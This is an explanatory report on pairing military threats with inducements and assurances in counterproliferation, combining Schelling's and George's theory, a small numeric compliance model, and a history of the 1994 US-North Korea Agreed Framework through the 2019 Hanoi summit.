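# Pairing military threats with inducements and assurances in counterproliferation

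## How a threat, an offer and an assurance work together

Counterproliferation is the effort to stop, delay or reverse a state's acquisition of a dangerous weapon or capability, by force if necessary. Governments have bombed reactors and invaded a country for this purpose. But much of the work is coercive diplomacy, which uses threats or limited force to persuade a state to stop or undo something. The state that makes the demand and the threat is the coercer, and the state that receives them is the target.

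Coercing states seldom rely on threats alone. Since the 1990s, the United States and its partners have offered North Korea reactors and fuel oil, Libya an end to its isolation, and Iran relief from sanctions, while keeping the option of using force. They also promised, sometimes explicitly and sometimes only by implication, to leave a state alone if it complied.

Such an offer can reward compliance, and it can also help convince the target that the coercer wants only to end a particular program and does not also seek, for example, the fall of the government. That reassurance matters because a state that expects an attack whether or not it complies has little reason to give up a weapon that might prevent one. A 2025 proposal would have states threaten rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) projects. A government that did so and then promised a rival a share of AI's benefits would also have to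 convince the rival that its aims were limited.

### The promise inside a threat

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that every coercive threat needs a matching promise. Someone who says "One more step and I shoot" also implies "And if you stop I won't." A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling had seen this at home. Hinting vaguely that he was about to get angry sometimes worked on one of his children, but it stopped working when another child pointed out that he was already angry.

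The promise separates coercion from disarming a state outright. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling contrasted taking what you want with making someone give it to you. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it to overcome an opponent's strength, whereas the power to hurt influences an opponent's choices and is most successful when held back. In his example from unarmed combat, a fighter can knock a man out with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he walks.

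An air strike on a weapons plant is brute force if its purpose is to destroy the plant, and coercion if its purpose is to make the government close the next plant itself. The people being bombed may not be able to tell which it is. The difference still matters for weapons programs, because bombs can wreck buildings, but opening records, admitting inspectors and keeping engineers from starting again all require the government's cooperation.

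Coercion also requires a bargain that both sides prefer to the threatened punishment. According to Schelling, complying must hurt the target less than the punishment would, and the coercer must value what the target can do for it much more than the target's suffering.

### Deterring an act and compelling one

A deterrent threat is meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Warning a state not to start a nuclear program is deterrence, but most counterproliferation is compellence, such as telling a state to dismantle a working plant.

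Assurances are easier to make credible in deterrence than in compellence. A deterring state visibly keeps its promise as long as the adversary stays back and the state does not attack. Under compellence, the target has to give something up before it learns whether the coercer is satisfied. Schelling's example was a demand to move back a mile. The adversary has to believe that no demand for a second mile will follow, and Schelling thought this was hard to show in advance except through a long record of keeping one's word.

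Schelling's account covers several ways in which disarmament makes the difficulty worse. A demand to "go back" leaves open how far, unlike a demand to "stop where you are." Once a coercive campaign begins, the coercer also has the opportunity and temptation to revise its aims. And when compliance takes time or has to last, Schelling argued, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. Coercers usually choose the repeatable threat for weapons programs, which is uncomfortable for the target because the bombers that enforce the agreement can also back a new demand.

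### The terms

The table sets out the main terms, with an invented exchange over a plant as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the coercer wants the target to do or stop doing | "Dismantle the plant by June." |
| Threat | The harm the coercer will do if the target refuses | "If it is running in July, we will bomb it." |
| Inducement | A benefit, promised for compliance, that the target does not already have | "If you dismantle it, we will build you a power station." |
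| Assurance | The promise, stated or implied, that the threatened harm will not come if the target complies | "If you dismantle it, we will not bomb you." |
| Negative security assurance | A promise not to attack a state, or not to use nuclear weapons against it | "We will not use nuclear weapons against you." |
| Security guarantee | A promise to help defend a state if others attack it, also called a positive security assurance | "If your neighbor invades, we will send troops." |

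The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, distinguishes inducements from assurances, though people often call both "carrots". An inducement adds a benefit, while an assurance makes the threat conditional on the target's refusal. The coercer has to give this assurance while the threat stands, so it cannot simply say that it means no harm.

Sanctions relief can be seen as either an offer or an assurance. Strictly, a promise of relief is an assurance because it is a promise to end a punishment, but a country already under sanctions will count relief as a gain. Pauly also notes a practical difference between sanctions and force. When a state promises to refrain from force or lift sanctions, it has usually not yet used the force but has already imposed the sanctions. Keeping a promise not to bomb may therefore require no action, while keeping a promise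 to end sanctions can require a good deal.

### What George added on offers

Schelling said little about how large an offer should be or when to make it. George and Simons took up these questions in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), using seven cases in which the United States had tried to coerce another state, from Japan in 1941 to Iraq in 1990–91. Alexander George, the political scientist who wrote the theoretical chapters, avoided the word "compellence" partly because it suggested a heavy reliance on threats. In his scheme, a coercer decides what to demand, whether to create a sense of urgency, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer an inducement too.

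A bigger demand increases the target's resistance, so a threat that would win a small concession may fail to win a large one. An offer reduces the target's motive to resist. George thought that a threat too weak to succeed alone might succeed when combined with an offer.

The book counts two of the seven episodes as clear successes, the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In both, President Kennedy combined threats with substantial concessions. In the Cuban crisis, he demanded the removal of the Soviet missiles but not of Fidel Castro's government. He also pledged not to invade the island and privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Pressure on Japan failed. Washington cut off the oil that the Japanese military depended on and demanded that Japan leave China, and Japan's leaders, who saw no acceptable way out, chose war.

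Seven cases with the same coercer cannot establish a rule, and George and Simons claimed only to have found conditions that favor success. One is clarity about the terms of settlement. They observed that a target may want precise terms because it fears that the coercer will interpret the agreement broadly or demand more once the crisis has passed. This is the worry about the second mile again, and their account treats it somewhat separately from the offer, which George sees mainly as a way to make compliance less burdensome.

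### The nuclear bargain

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons typically use about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both, so a state that makes its own reactor fuel also has much of what it needs to make a bomb. Plutonium forms inside uranium-fueled reactors, and a state can extract it from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which use inspections, cameras, seals and material accounts to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the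 United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, commit to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already pairs a restriction with civil program access, meaning help with or permission for peaceful use of the technology. A coercer that offers reactors or fuel in return for closing a suspect plant is proposing a more specific version of that exchange. The target state may reply that it already had a right to the technology. States dispute how far that right extends because the treaty does not mention enrichment by name.

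The treaty's text also contains no promise that the five will leave the others alone. In *Security Assurances*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2010) recounts that the states that gave up nuclear weapons sought pledges that the nuclear powers would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, and pledges of help if anyone did. The nuclear powers have given such pledges, though not always in forms as strong as the other states wanted. Knopf also noted that scholars had felt no need to test Schelling's point about the promise inside a threat because it follows so directly from logic. He knew of no study that had counted how often deterrence fails for lack of a believable assurance.

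### A small model of compliance

To illustrate how the threat, offer and assurance interact, this report uses its own model with invented numbers. Suppose the target values its weapons program at 40 and would lose 100 if attacked. Let p be the target's estimate of the chance of an attack if it defies the demand, and q its estimate of the chance if it complies. Both estimates may be wrong.

If the target defies, it can expect 40 − 100p. If it complies, it gives up the program and can expect whatever reward it thinks it will receive, minus 100q. Compliance is the better choice when

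expected reward + 100(p − q) > 40.

The threat enters this condition only through the gap between p and q. With no reward on offer, three cases show what follows.

| Chance of attack if it defies (p) | Chance of attack if it complies (q) | 100(p − q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 | Refuses |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | Complies |

In the first case, the target refuses even though it thinks refusal will very likely bring an attack, because it thinks an attack is about as likely as not if it complies. The second case might arise if the coercer sent more bombers or recruited an ally that wanted the target's government gone. Defiance is now more dangerous, but the danger after compliance has grown by more, so the stronger threat is less effective than the weaker one. In the third case, the threat returns to its original level, the assurance is more believable,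 and the target complies.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro give a reason to expect q to rise with p, although the arithmetic doesn't require it. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), they argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, because a country that can attack without losing much itself can also do so after the target has complied. They say a strong state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint toward those who gave in before. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the wider tension in which steps that strengthen a threat weaken the promise to withhold it.

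q also seems harder to lower than p is to raise. Brandon Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) compares how states signal resolve with how they signal good intentions. A resolved state can often find an action that only an irresolute one would regret. But the most prominent friendly gestures tend to leave even a well-meaning state more exposed, so such states hesitate to make them and end up looking much like hostile ones. A state's growing power makes its good intentions even harder to signal, because it may be behaving well only while others can still punish it.

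Kydd and McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a formal model in which threats are widely useful but assurances are necessary only where war would result without them. This need not conflict with Schelling's account, in which a promise is part of any coercive threat and may go unspoken. Where the target already believes that promise, q is low and a further declaration adds little. In the illustration, a target that put p at 0.8 and q at 0.1 would comply without a reward or further promise. Disputes over weapons programs seldom start with q that low, because the coercer is usually a much stronger state with other quarrels to pursue.

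Disarming can also increase the harm an attack would do. The condition above sets that harm at 100 whether or not the target has complied, but a state without its program may be easier to invade. Suppose the harm rises to 150 after compliance. The third case then comes to 80 − 45, or 35, and the target refuses even though it trusts the coercer as much as before. To win compliance, the coercer would now have to bring q below about 0.27 instead of 0.4. Pauly makes the general point that a state is more likely to stand firm now if a settlement would reduce its relative power, because it would then be less able to resist later demands. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is doubtful because its maker will later have both reason and power to break it.

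The model is also crude in counting the program at full value even after an attack that might well destroy it, which makes defiance look better than it often is. It also treats compliance as a single act, when real disarmament proceeds in stages and either side can stop partway.

### An offer as payment and an offer as evidence

In the first case, the left side of the condition comes to 30 and the target needs more than 40. An offer can close this gap by raising the expected reward by more than 10. The expected reward is the value of the benefit multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so if the target sees only even odds of delivery, the benefit has to be worth more than 20. In the second case, with the same odds, it has to be worth more than 40, the value of the program itself.

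A large enough offer can win over a target that still fears attack, but the more it fears attack, the larger the offer must be. A target that doubts the coercer's promise not to attack is also likely to doubt that the coercer will deliver what it offers. A government that expects to be bombed despite such a promise has little reason to trust the coercer to finish a power station over ten years.

The other way to close the gap is to lower q. An offer can do this if the target takes it as evidence of limited aims, even if the benefit itself is worth very little. If the offer alone moves the target's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.35, the left side rises to 45 and the target complies even if the reward is worth nothing to it. An offer can have this effect only if a coercer intent on attacking anyway would be less willing to make it than one with limited aims.

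Pauly argues that offering a benefit can persuade a target that punishment is not inevitable, especially if making the offer hurts the coercer politically at home. His example is the United States' offer in August 2013 to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, which he says helped speed up the secret talks that eventually led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Because Iran also wanted enrichment for its own sake, the example does not show how much of the offer's effect came from reassurance and how much from the benefit itself.

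Mixed cases of this kind are probably common, and the two effects together can produce compliance when neither would alone. In the first case, an expected reward of 5 raises the total to 35, and a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.44 raises it to 36, but the target complies only when both changes raise it to 41.

An offer can also lower p, if the target reads it as a sign that the coercer has lost its resolve. According to George and Simons, Kennedy's early signals in 1961 that he would settle for a neutral Laos seem to have encouraged his opponents. The Communist governments rejected the American-backed proposal, and their allies in Laos opened a major new offensive. Suppose an offer lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3 but also lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6. The gap is still 0.3, so the coercer gains only what the reward is worth. An offer is useful as evidence only if it reduces the target's fear of attack after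 compliance by more than it reduces the fear of attack after defiance.

In the cases that follow, what the target asked for next is often the best clue to whether an offer compensated it or changed its estimate of q. A government that haggles over the size of a benefit and its delivery date is treating the offer as compensation. If a government accepts the benefit but keeps demanding protection against attack, its estimate of q has probably not changed much.

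## North Korea, 1993–2019: reactors and fuel oil for a nuclear freeze

In 1994, the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the complex where North Korea made its plutonium. That October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to stop producing plutonium. The United States agreed to arrange for two nuclear power reactors and a yearly supply of fuel oil, and to give assurances against nuclear attack. North Korea kept its plutonium plants shut for eight years, but during that time it secretly began working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb.

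### The missing plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The next year it started a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 60 miles from Pyongyang. The reactor could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, used graphite to slow its neutrons and ran on natural uranium. Robert Litwak (2017), in *Preventing North Korea’s Nuclear Breakout*, explains that this design suited North Korea because the reactor needed no imported enriched fuel. By the late 1980s, North Korea was also building a plutonium reprocessing plant and two larger reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts.

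IAEA inspections began in 1992. According to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the waste left from reprocessing did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea said it had separated, which suggested that it had plutonium it had not declared. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name.) The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise the buildings and refused a visit on the grounds that the buildings were military installations.

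In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which North Korea's safeguards agreement provided for in such disputes. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, after talks with the United States, but let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals.

American officials suspected that North Korea had replaced the reactor's fuel during a shutdown in 1989 and extracted enough plutonium for two bombs. North Korea said that the reactor still held its first load. Testing the fuel was the best remaining way to find out who was right, but in May 1994 North Korea unloaded the core so hastily that inspectors could not carry out the tests. The 8,000 unloaded rods also contained enough plutonium for another four or five bombs, and the plant that could extract it was nearby.

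### Strike plans, sanctions and Carter's visit

The Pentagon prepared to destroy the Yongbyon plant with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), William Perry believed the strike would succeed without spreading radiation. He decided against it because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought a strike would "almost certainly" have meant war, according to History News Network's *The Part of Jimmy Carter’s Legacy Everyone Wants to Forget*. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned of a million casualties and a cost of $1 trillion.

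South Korea would have suffered most of this. Its defense minister told Perry in April 1994, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). Bombing also would not have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had separated in 1989 or where it was.

President Clinton chose instead to seek United Nations sanctions and reinforce the troops in South Korea. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and it left the IAEA on June 13. Three days later, Clinton decided to send substantial reinforcements. That same day, former president Jimmy Carter was meeting Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and leader, in Pyongyang.

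Carter had gone to North Korea with the administration's reluctant permission. He announced on CNN that Kim had agreed to freeze the nuclear program, and added without authorization that Washington was dropping its push for sanctions. The administration decided to use the opening and told the North Koreans that a freeze had to include not refueling the reactor. On June 22 it suspended the sanctions effort. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* criticized the reversal at the time.

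Analysts disagree about whether American threats or inducements worked. *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that Washington tried coercion for nearly three years and failed, then tried cooperation and succeeded. Robert Reardon's *Nuclear Bargaining* (2010) compared the case with South Korea and Libya and also found that inducements had worked on North Korea, while threats and sanctions had led it to escalate.

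The timing gives this view some support. North Korea unloaded the reactor and left the IAEA while American pressure was rising, and it offered the freeze when Carter, who had standing in Washington, came to talk. But Kim also faced the prospect of a sanctions vote and more American troops when he made the offer. Years later, in remarks carried by iNFOnews, Perry said of the American warnings of 1994 that "then we really meant it." Nobody can know what Kim would have offered Carter without this pressure.

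### What the two governments promised

Kim Il Sung died in July, and his son Kim Jong Il took over. Gallucci and the North Korean diplomat Kang Sok Ju signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on October 21. The IAEA circulated the four-page document as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

North Korea agreed to freeze its working graphite reactor, two unfinished ones, its reprocessing plant and its fuel-rod plant within a month, and eventually to dismantle them. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. The 8,000 spent fuel rods would go into safe storage, and North Korea would not reprocess them. It would also stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and take steps to implement an earlier declaration in which both Koreas had renounced reprocessing and enrichment.

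The United States agreed to organize a consortium that would supply two light-water reactors, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, by a "target date" of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea was giving up. Both sides would reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, open liaison offices in each other's capitals and, if things went well, exchange ambassadors.

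In a single sentence, the United States promised to provide "formal assurances" against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. This negative security assurance did not cover conventional attacks, so it gave North Korea no written protection from the kind of strike the Pentagon had planned, which was the attack the North had most recently had reason to fear.

The American promises also depended on Congress. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton pledged to Kim Jong Il that he would use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If those arrangements fell through for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would have the United States provide both itself, subject to the approval of Congress. Clinton could sign the deal without a vote because it was an executive agreement, but the Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S.-North Korea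 Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, pointed out that Congress had a critical role in carrying it out. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses, and many of them disliked the agreement.

The two sides were to act in the following order.

| Stage | United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Give written assurances about the reactors and oil | Freeze the plutonium facilities and admit monitors |
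| First three months | Start oil deliveries and reduce trade barriers | Reduce trade barriers |
| During construction | Deliver 500,000 tons of oil a year | Maintain the freeze and leave the spent fuel in storage |
| When much of the building work is done | Hold back the key nuclear components | Account for all past plutonium and accept full inspections |
| Final stage | Deliver the nuclear components and finish both reactors | Finish dismantling the old facilities |

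### Why light-water reactors, and why they came last

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to slow its neutrons and runs on enriched uranium. North Korea could not make that fuel in 1994, so foreign suppliers could have cut off its supply. Operators also have to shut down such a reactor to remove fuel, which makes diverting it to weapons easier to notice. The GAO (1998), the audit agency of Congress, reported that American officials called the design more proliferation-resistant than North Korea's graphite reactors. The difference is one of degree because light-water reactors also produce plutonium.

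The United States would have preferred not to offer reactors. Gallucci told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), that coal-fired plants would have been better and that his team had proposed conventional plants. The North Koreans insisted on modern nuclear technology. This made the inducement a form of access to a civil nuclear program and let North Korea present the deal as an exchange of old reactors for new ones.

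The promised light-water reactors would have produced 2,000 megawatts, far more than the roughly 255 from all three graphite reactors together, but North Korea had no power grid ready for that much electricity. Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, remarked that nobody had even seen power lines leading away from the existing reactors. North Korea was also to repay the investment, interest-free, over 20 years after completion, according to the Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

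Putting the reactors last gave the United States leverage, since North Korea could not receive the nuclear components until it had told the truth about its past plutonium production. North Korea also had leverage because its facilities were intact, the spent fuel was still in the country, and it could break the seals whenever it chose.

The same sequence gave each side a reason to doubt the other. The United States had to worry that North Korea would collect oil for years without answering the question that had started the crisis, then walk away before the inspections. North Korea had to worry about disclosing everything, and so ending the uncertainty about whether it had a bomb, while the reactors were still shells that could not produce electricity. The Americans might then raise a new objection and leave them unfinished. This was Schelling's problem of the second mile, the fear that meeting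 one demand will bring another, made harder by a construction project lasting a decade.

### Late oil and a slow building site

The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply the reactors and oil. South Korea later agreed to pay 70 percent of the cost of the reactors, which KEDO estimated at $4.6 billion in 1998, and Japan promised $1 billion. The United States was mainly responsible for the oil. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, with other countries paying the rest.

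Other countries did not contribute enough money for the fuel oil. By July 1998, American diplomats had approached 37 countries, and Kuwait alone had refused several times. KEDO was buying oil on credit and had begun the year $47 million in debt. Congress had provided what the administration requested, but the request was too small, partly because skeptical members had come to treat Christopher's estimate as a limit.

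The GAO, in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), traced the deliveries. Each year's oil was due by late October.

| Delivery year | Tons delivered | Cost | Final shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8 million | October 1995, on time |
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | October 1996, on time |
| 1997 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | January 1998, three months late |
| 1998 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | February 1999, four months late |

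North Korea received nearly all the oil it was promised, but on an unpredictable schedule. In some months no tanker came, while in October 1996 KEDO delivered 103,500 tons, more than a fifth of the year's supply, to ports that struggled to unload it. The oil mattered to North Korea because the annual supply of 500,000 tons was about 45 percent of the heavy fuel oil it needed. North Korean officials pressed for a schedule with firm dates. KEDO first gave them a provisional one in February 1999, warning that it depended on funding from several legislatures. State Department officials had a minor complaint of their own, having seen some evidence that North Korea had put perhaps 5 percent of the oil to unauthorized uses.

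In May 1998, North Korea's foreign ministry accused Washington of "empty words" and threatened serious consequences. North Korean workers began maintenance on the frozen reprocessing plant, work that the agreement allowed and the IAEA supervised. At a Senate hearing that July, the State Department's Rust Deming insisted that the United States was meeting its obligations, though not always on time. Senator John Kerry, treating the oil as evidence of American intentions, asked whether reliability wasn't a critical way of showing good faith. Oil delivered four months late can still heat homes, but the delay does little to persuade a suspicious government that a larger promise, due in 2003, will be kept.

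The two governments had made even less progress toward normal relations. Deming cited easier financial transactions, such as the use of American credit cards, but said North Korean provocations, including submarine incursions into South Korea, made it hard to win support for lifting sanctions. Neither government had opened a liaison office. Deming blamed the North Koreans, who would not let the United States bring supplies for its office across the border from South Korea. The United States did not lift broader trade restrictions until June 2000, more than five years after the three-month deadline.

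Construction of the reactors fell years behind the 2003 target. KEDO's main contract took effect only in 2000, after long negotiations over who would pay. North Korea added to the delays in April 2000 by withdrawing about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over contract terms, and the contractor brought in about 430 people from Uzbekistan. KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records that excavation for the reactor buildings began only in September 2001. By the end of that year, the project had used more than $745 million in loans.

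Higher oil prices added to the strain. KEDO paid about $91 million for the oil it delivered in 2001, nearly twice the bill for 1998, and finished that year's quota four months late. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the Clinton administration had considered replacing one of the two reactors with a conventional power plant, partly because the oil was getting more expensive. A conventional plant would have been quicker to build.

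### From a pledge of no hostile intent to the collapse

Relations worsened sharply in 1998, when American intelligence found a large underground site that might have hidden a nuclear facility and North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. In 1999 Clinton sent Perry, who had left office, to Pyongyang with a broader proposal linking normal relations to limits on missiles. North Korea suspended its missile tests that September. In a joint communiqué in October 2000, the two governments declared that neither would have hostile intent toward the other. The declaration went well beyond the nuclear assurance of 1994, though it stated present intentions and came from an administration with three months left in office. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright met Kim Jong Il later that month to discuss ending his long-range missile program, but the two governments did not complete a deal.

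President George W. Bush's administration was divided about North Korea from the start. An internal review in June 2001 recommended seeking better implementation of the Agreed Framework. In January 2002, Bush named North Korea, Iran and Iraq as members of an "axis of evil." Litwak observes that the administration never made clear whether it wanted to change North Korea's behavior or its government. A promise about nuclear weapons alone does little to reassure a government whose rival is debating whether to remove it, so in the earlier model this ambiguity raises q, the target's estimate of the chance of attack if it complies.

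A dispute over inspecting North Korea's past plutonium production was also becoming more urgent as construction advanced. Workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, and KEDO planned to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before that delivery. The IAEA had calculated that checking the past production would take three to four years, so the work had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to keep the reactors on schedule. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea had not agreed even to discuss this work. The Agreed Framework was therefore heading for another delay or confrontation even without the discovery of a secret program.

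That discovery came first. On October 16, 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a program to enrich uranium for weapons during talks in Pyongyang. North Korea later denied having said this. The rest of the agreement came apart in less than three months:

- On November 14, KEDO's board suspended the oil, beginning with the December shipment.
- On December 12, North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze because the oil had stopped.
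- On December 22, it started cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.
- On January 10, 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea next asked for a nonaggression pact. Eight years of fuel oil had evidently not persuaded Pyongyang that it was safe from attack, or at least it still found the demand useful. RFE/RL reported in early 2003 that Washington was willing to talk but would make no further concessions. American forces invaded Iraq two months later.

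KEDO suspended construction at the end of 2003. Its last workers left the site on January 8, 2006, according to Brookings (2006). Its board ended the project that May, blaming North Korea's failure to meet its obligations. North Korea never received a working reactor under the Agreed Framework.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The freeze lasted from late 1994 to the end of 2002. Gallucci's testimony and Litwak's account make a rough estimate possible.

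| Source of plutonium | Bombs' worth of plutonium | Effect of the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| The 5-megawatt reactor, running for eight more years | About 8, at one a year | Prevented production |
| The 8,000 rods unloaded in 1994 | 4 to 6 | Delayed extraction until 2003 |
| The 50- and 200-megawatt reactors | About 30 a year once both were running | Stopped construction |

Without counting the larger reactors, North Korea could have had enough separated plutonium for 12 to 14 more bombs by the end of 2002. Gallucci told the Senate in 1998 that the known facilities would have produced enough for about 10 by that year, which is consistent with the 2002 estimate. Both figures assume the small reactor would have run steadily, and it might not have.

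The larger reactors make the upper end of the range very uncertain. If both had run at full power from 1999 through 2002, they would have added about 120 bombs' worth of plutonium. But North Korea went through a famine and an industrial collapse in the 1990s and might not have finished either one. They deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea did not complete them after 2002 either. The loss of these reactors was probably the agreement's most lasting effect.

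The United States paid a modest share of the cost. It gave North Korea just over $1.2 billion in aid of all kinds between 1995 and 2009, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009). About 40 percent of that, or some $480 million, was energy assistance, including oil supplied under a later agreement in 2007.

### Three explanations for the failure

Many critics of the Agreed Framework say that North Korea cheated from early on. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* reports that Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement's implementation at the State Department, said American officials had known of the uranium enrichment effort since 1998. In 2002, American officials believed it had begun in the mid- or late 1990s. Allegations were public well before the agreement collapsed. A congressional hearing reproduced in HRNK's *North Korea Leveraging Uncertainty*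 (2021) includes a complaint that North Korea might be pursuing a uranium weapon while the fuel oil it received was about to cost $100 million a year.

Enrichment was a serious breach of the Agreed Framework, which does not mention it by name but committed North Korea to implementing the declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced it. The effort began years before Bush's speech, so the speech cannot have caused it. The dates do not settle the motive. North Korea may never have intended to give up the bomb, or it may have started enrichment as insurance when the oil came late and the reactors had not been built. A start in 1995 would favor the first explanation and a start in 1998 the second, but the available estimates cover both years.

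But cheating does not explain the eight-year freeze. North Korea's quickest way to a bomb was to reprocess the fuel rods it already had, yet it left them sealed in storage until KEDO stopped the oil shipments. Nor does cheating explain why the agreement ended when it did, if Washington had suspected enrichment since 1998 and kept sending oil.

North Korea's explanation was that the United States did not deliver what it had promised. The record supports this claim on trade and diplomatic relations, where Washington did little for five years. The claim is weaker on the oil, which arrived late but in full until the cutoff. The reactors are harder to judge. By 2002 they could no longer be ready by 2003, but that was a target date, and North Korea's labor dispute and refusal to discuss inspections were among the causes of delay. The enrichment effort was also under way well before that date. Slow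 delivery could have made North Korea more inclined to hedge, but no US failure to deliver by 1998 released North Korea from the ban on enrichment.

Litwak argues that the agreement worked on plutonium and that the United States was wrong to abandon it. In his view, the Bush administration gave up a freeze on a plutonium program "of known scope and known urgency" to confront a uranium program whose scope and urgency it did not know. Early in 2003, Ash Carter and Perry warned in *The Crisis Last Time* that North Korea could turn the stored rods into material for about five bombs within weeks. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods, and Litwak estimates that its renewed access to plutonium provided the material for its first six to eight weapons. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

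The order of events supports this account of the oil cutoff's effect. North Korea had kept the plutonium facilities frozen through late oil deliveries, the missile crisis of 1998 and the "axis of evil" speech, but it restarted them within weeks of losing the oil. The uranium program proved slower. North Korea first showed foreigners an enrichment plant in 2010, although it may have had others. But continuing the deliveries would have rewarded a government that was breaking its word, and other states might have noticed. KEDO could have kept the oil flowing for a limited time while Washington demanded an end to enrichment, which would have risked far less than an immediate cutoff. Nobody made that offer, so it is unknown whether North Korea would have given up enrichment in return.

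### The 2005 statement and the Hanoi summit

The United States resumed negotiations with North Korea in talks that also included South Korea, China, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programs and returning to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The others offered energy aid and steps toward normal relations. The United States also declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons, whereas the 1994 assurance had covered only nuclear weapons.

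The six governments did not settle the old question of whether the reactor or disarmament should come first. Their statement committed them only to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time," and the next day North Korea announced that it would need the reactor before it gave up its weapons. Days before the statement, the US Treasury had acted against a bank in Macau that held North Korean money, and about $25 million was later frozen there. North Korea boycotted the talks because the money was frozen, and then carried out its nuclear test.

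A follow-up deal in 2007 offered fuel oil for smaller steps. In July of that year, IAEA inspectors confirmed that North Korea had shut down the Yongbyon facilities. The deal broke down in 2008 over how to verify what North Korea had declared, much as the 1993 inspections had, and the inspectors left again in April 2009.

By the time President Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea had tested six nuclear devices, as well as missiles that could reach the United States. At their Singapore summit the year before, the two leaders had endorsed denuclearization. But the National Security Archive noted in a document collection published for the Hanoi summit that their governments disagreed about what the word meant and which steps should come first. North Korean officials had also said that American assurances had "tricked" Libya's leader, Muammar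 Qaddafi, into disarming before his overthrow.

Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in return for the removal of the main UN sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more, including enrichment sites outside Yongbyon, and his team proposed a much larger deal in which North Korea would give up its whole arsenal. The Americans judged that Kim's terms would give away most of their economic leverage and let him keep his weapons. They ended the summit early without an agreement.

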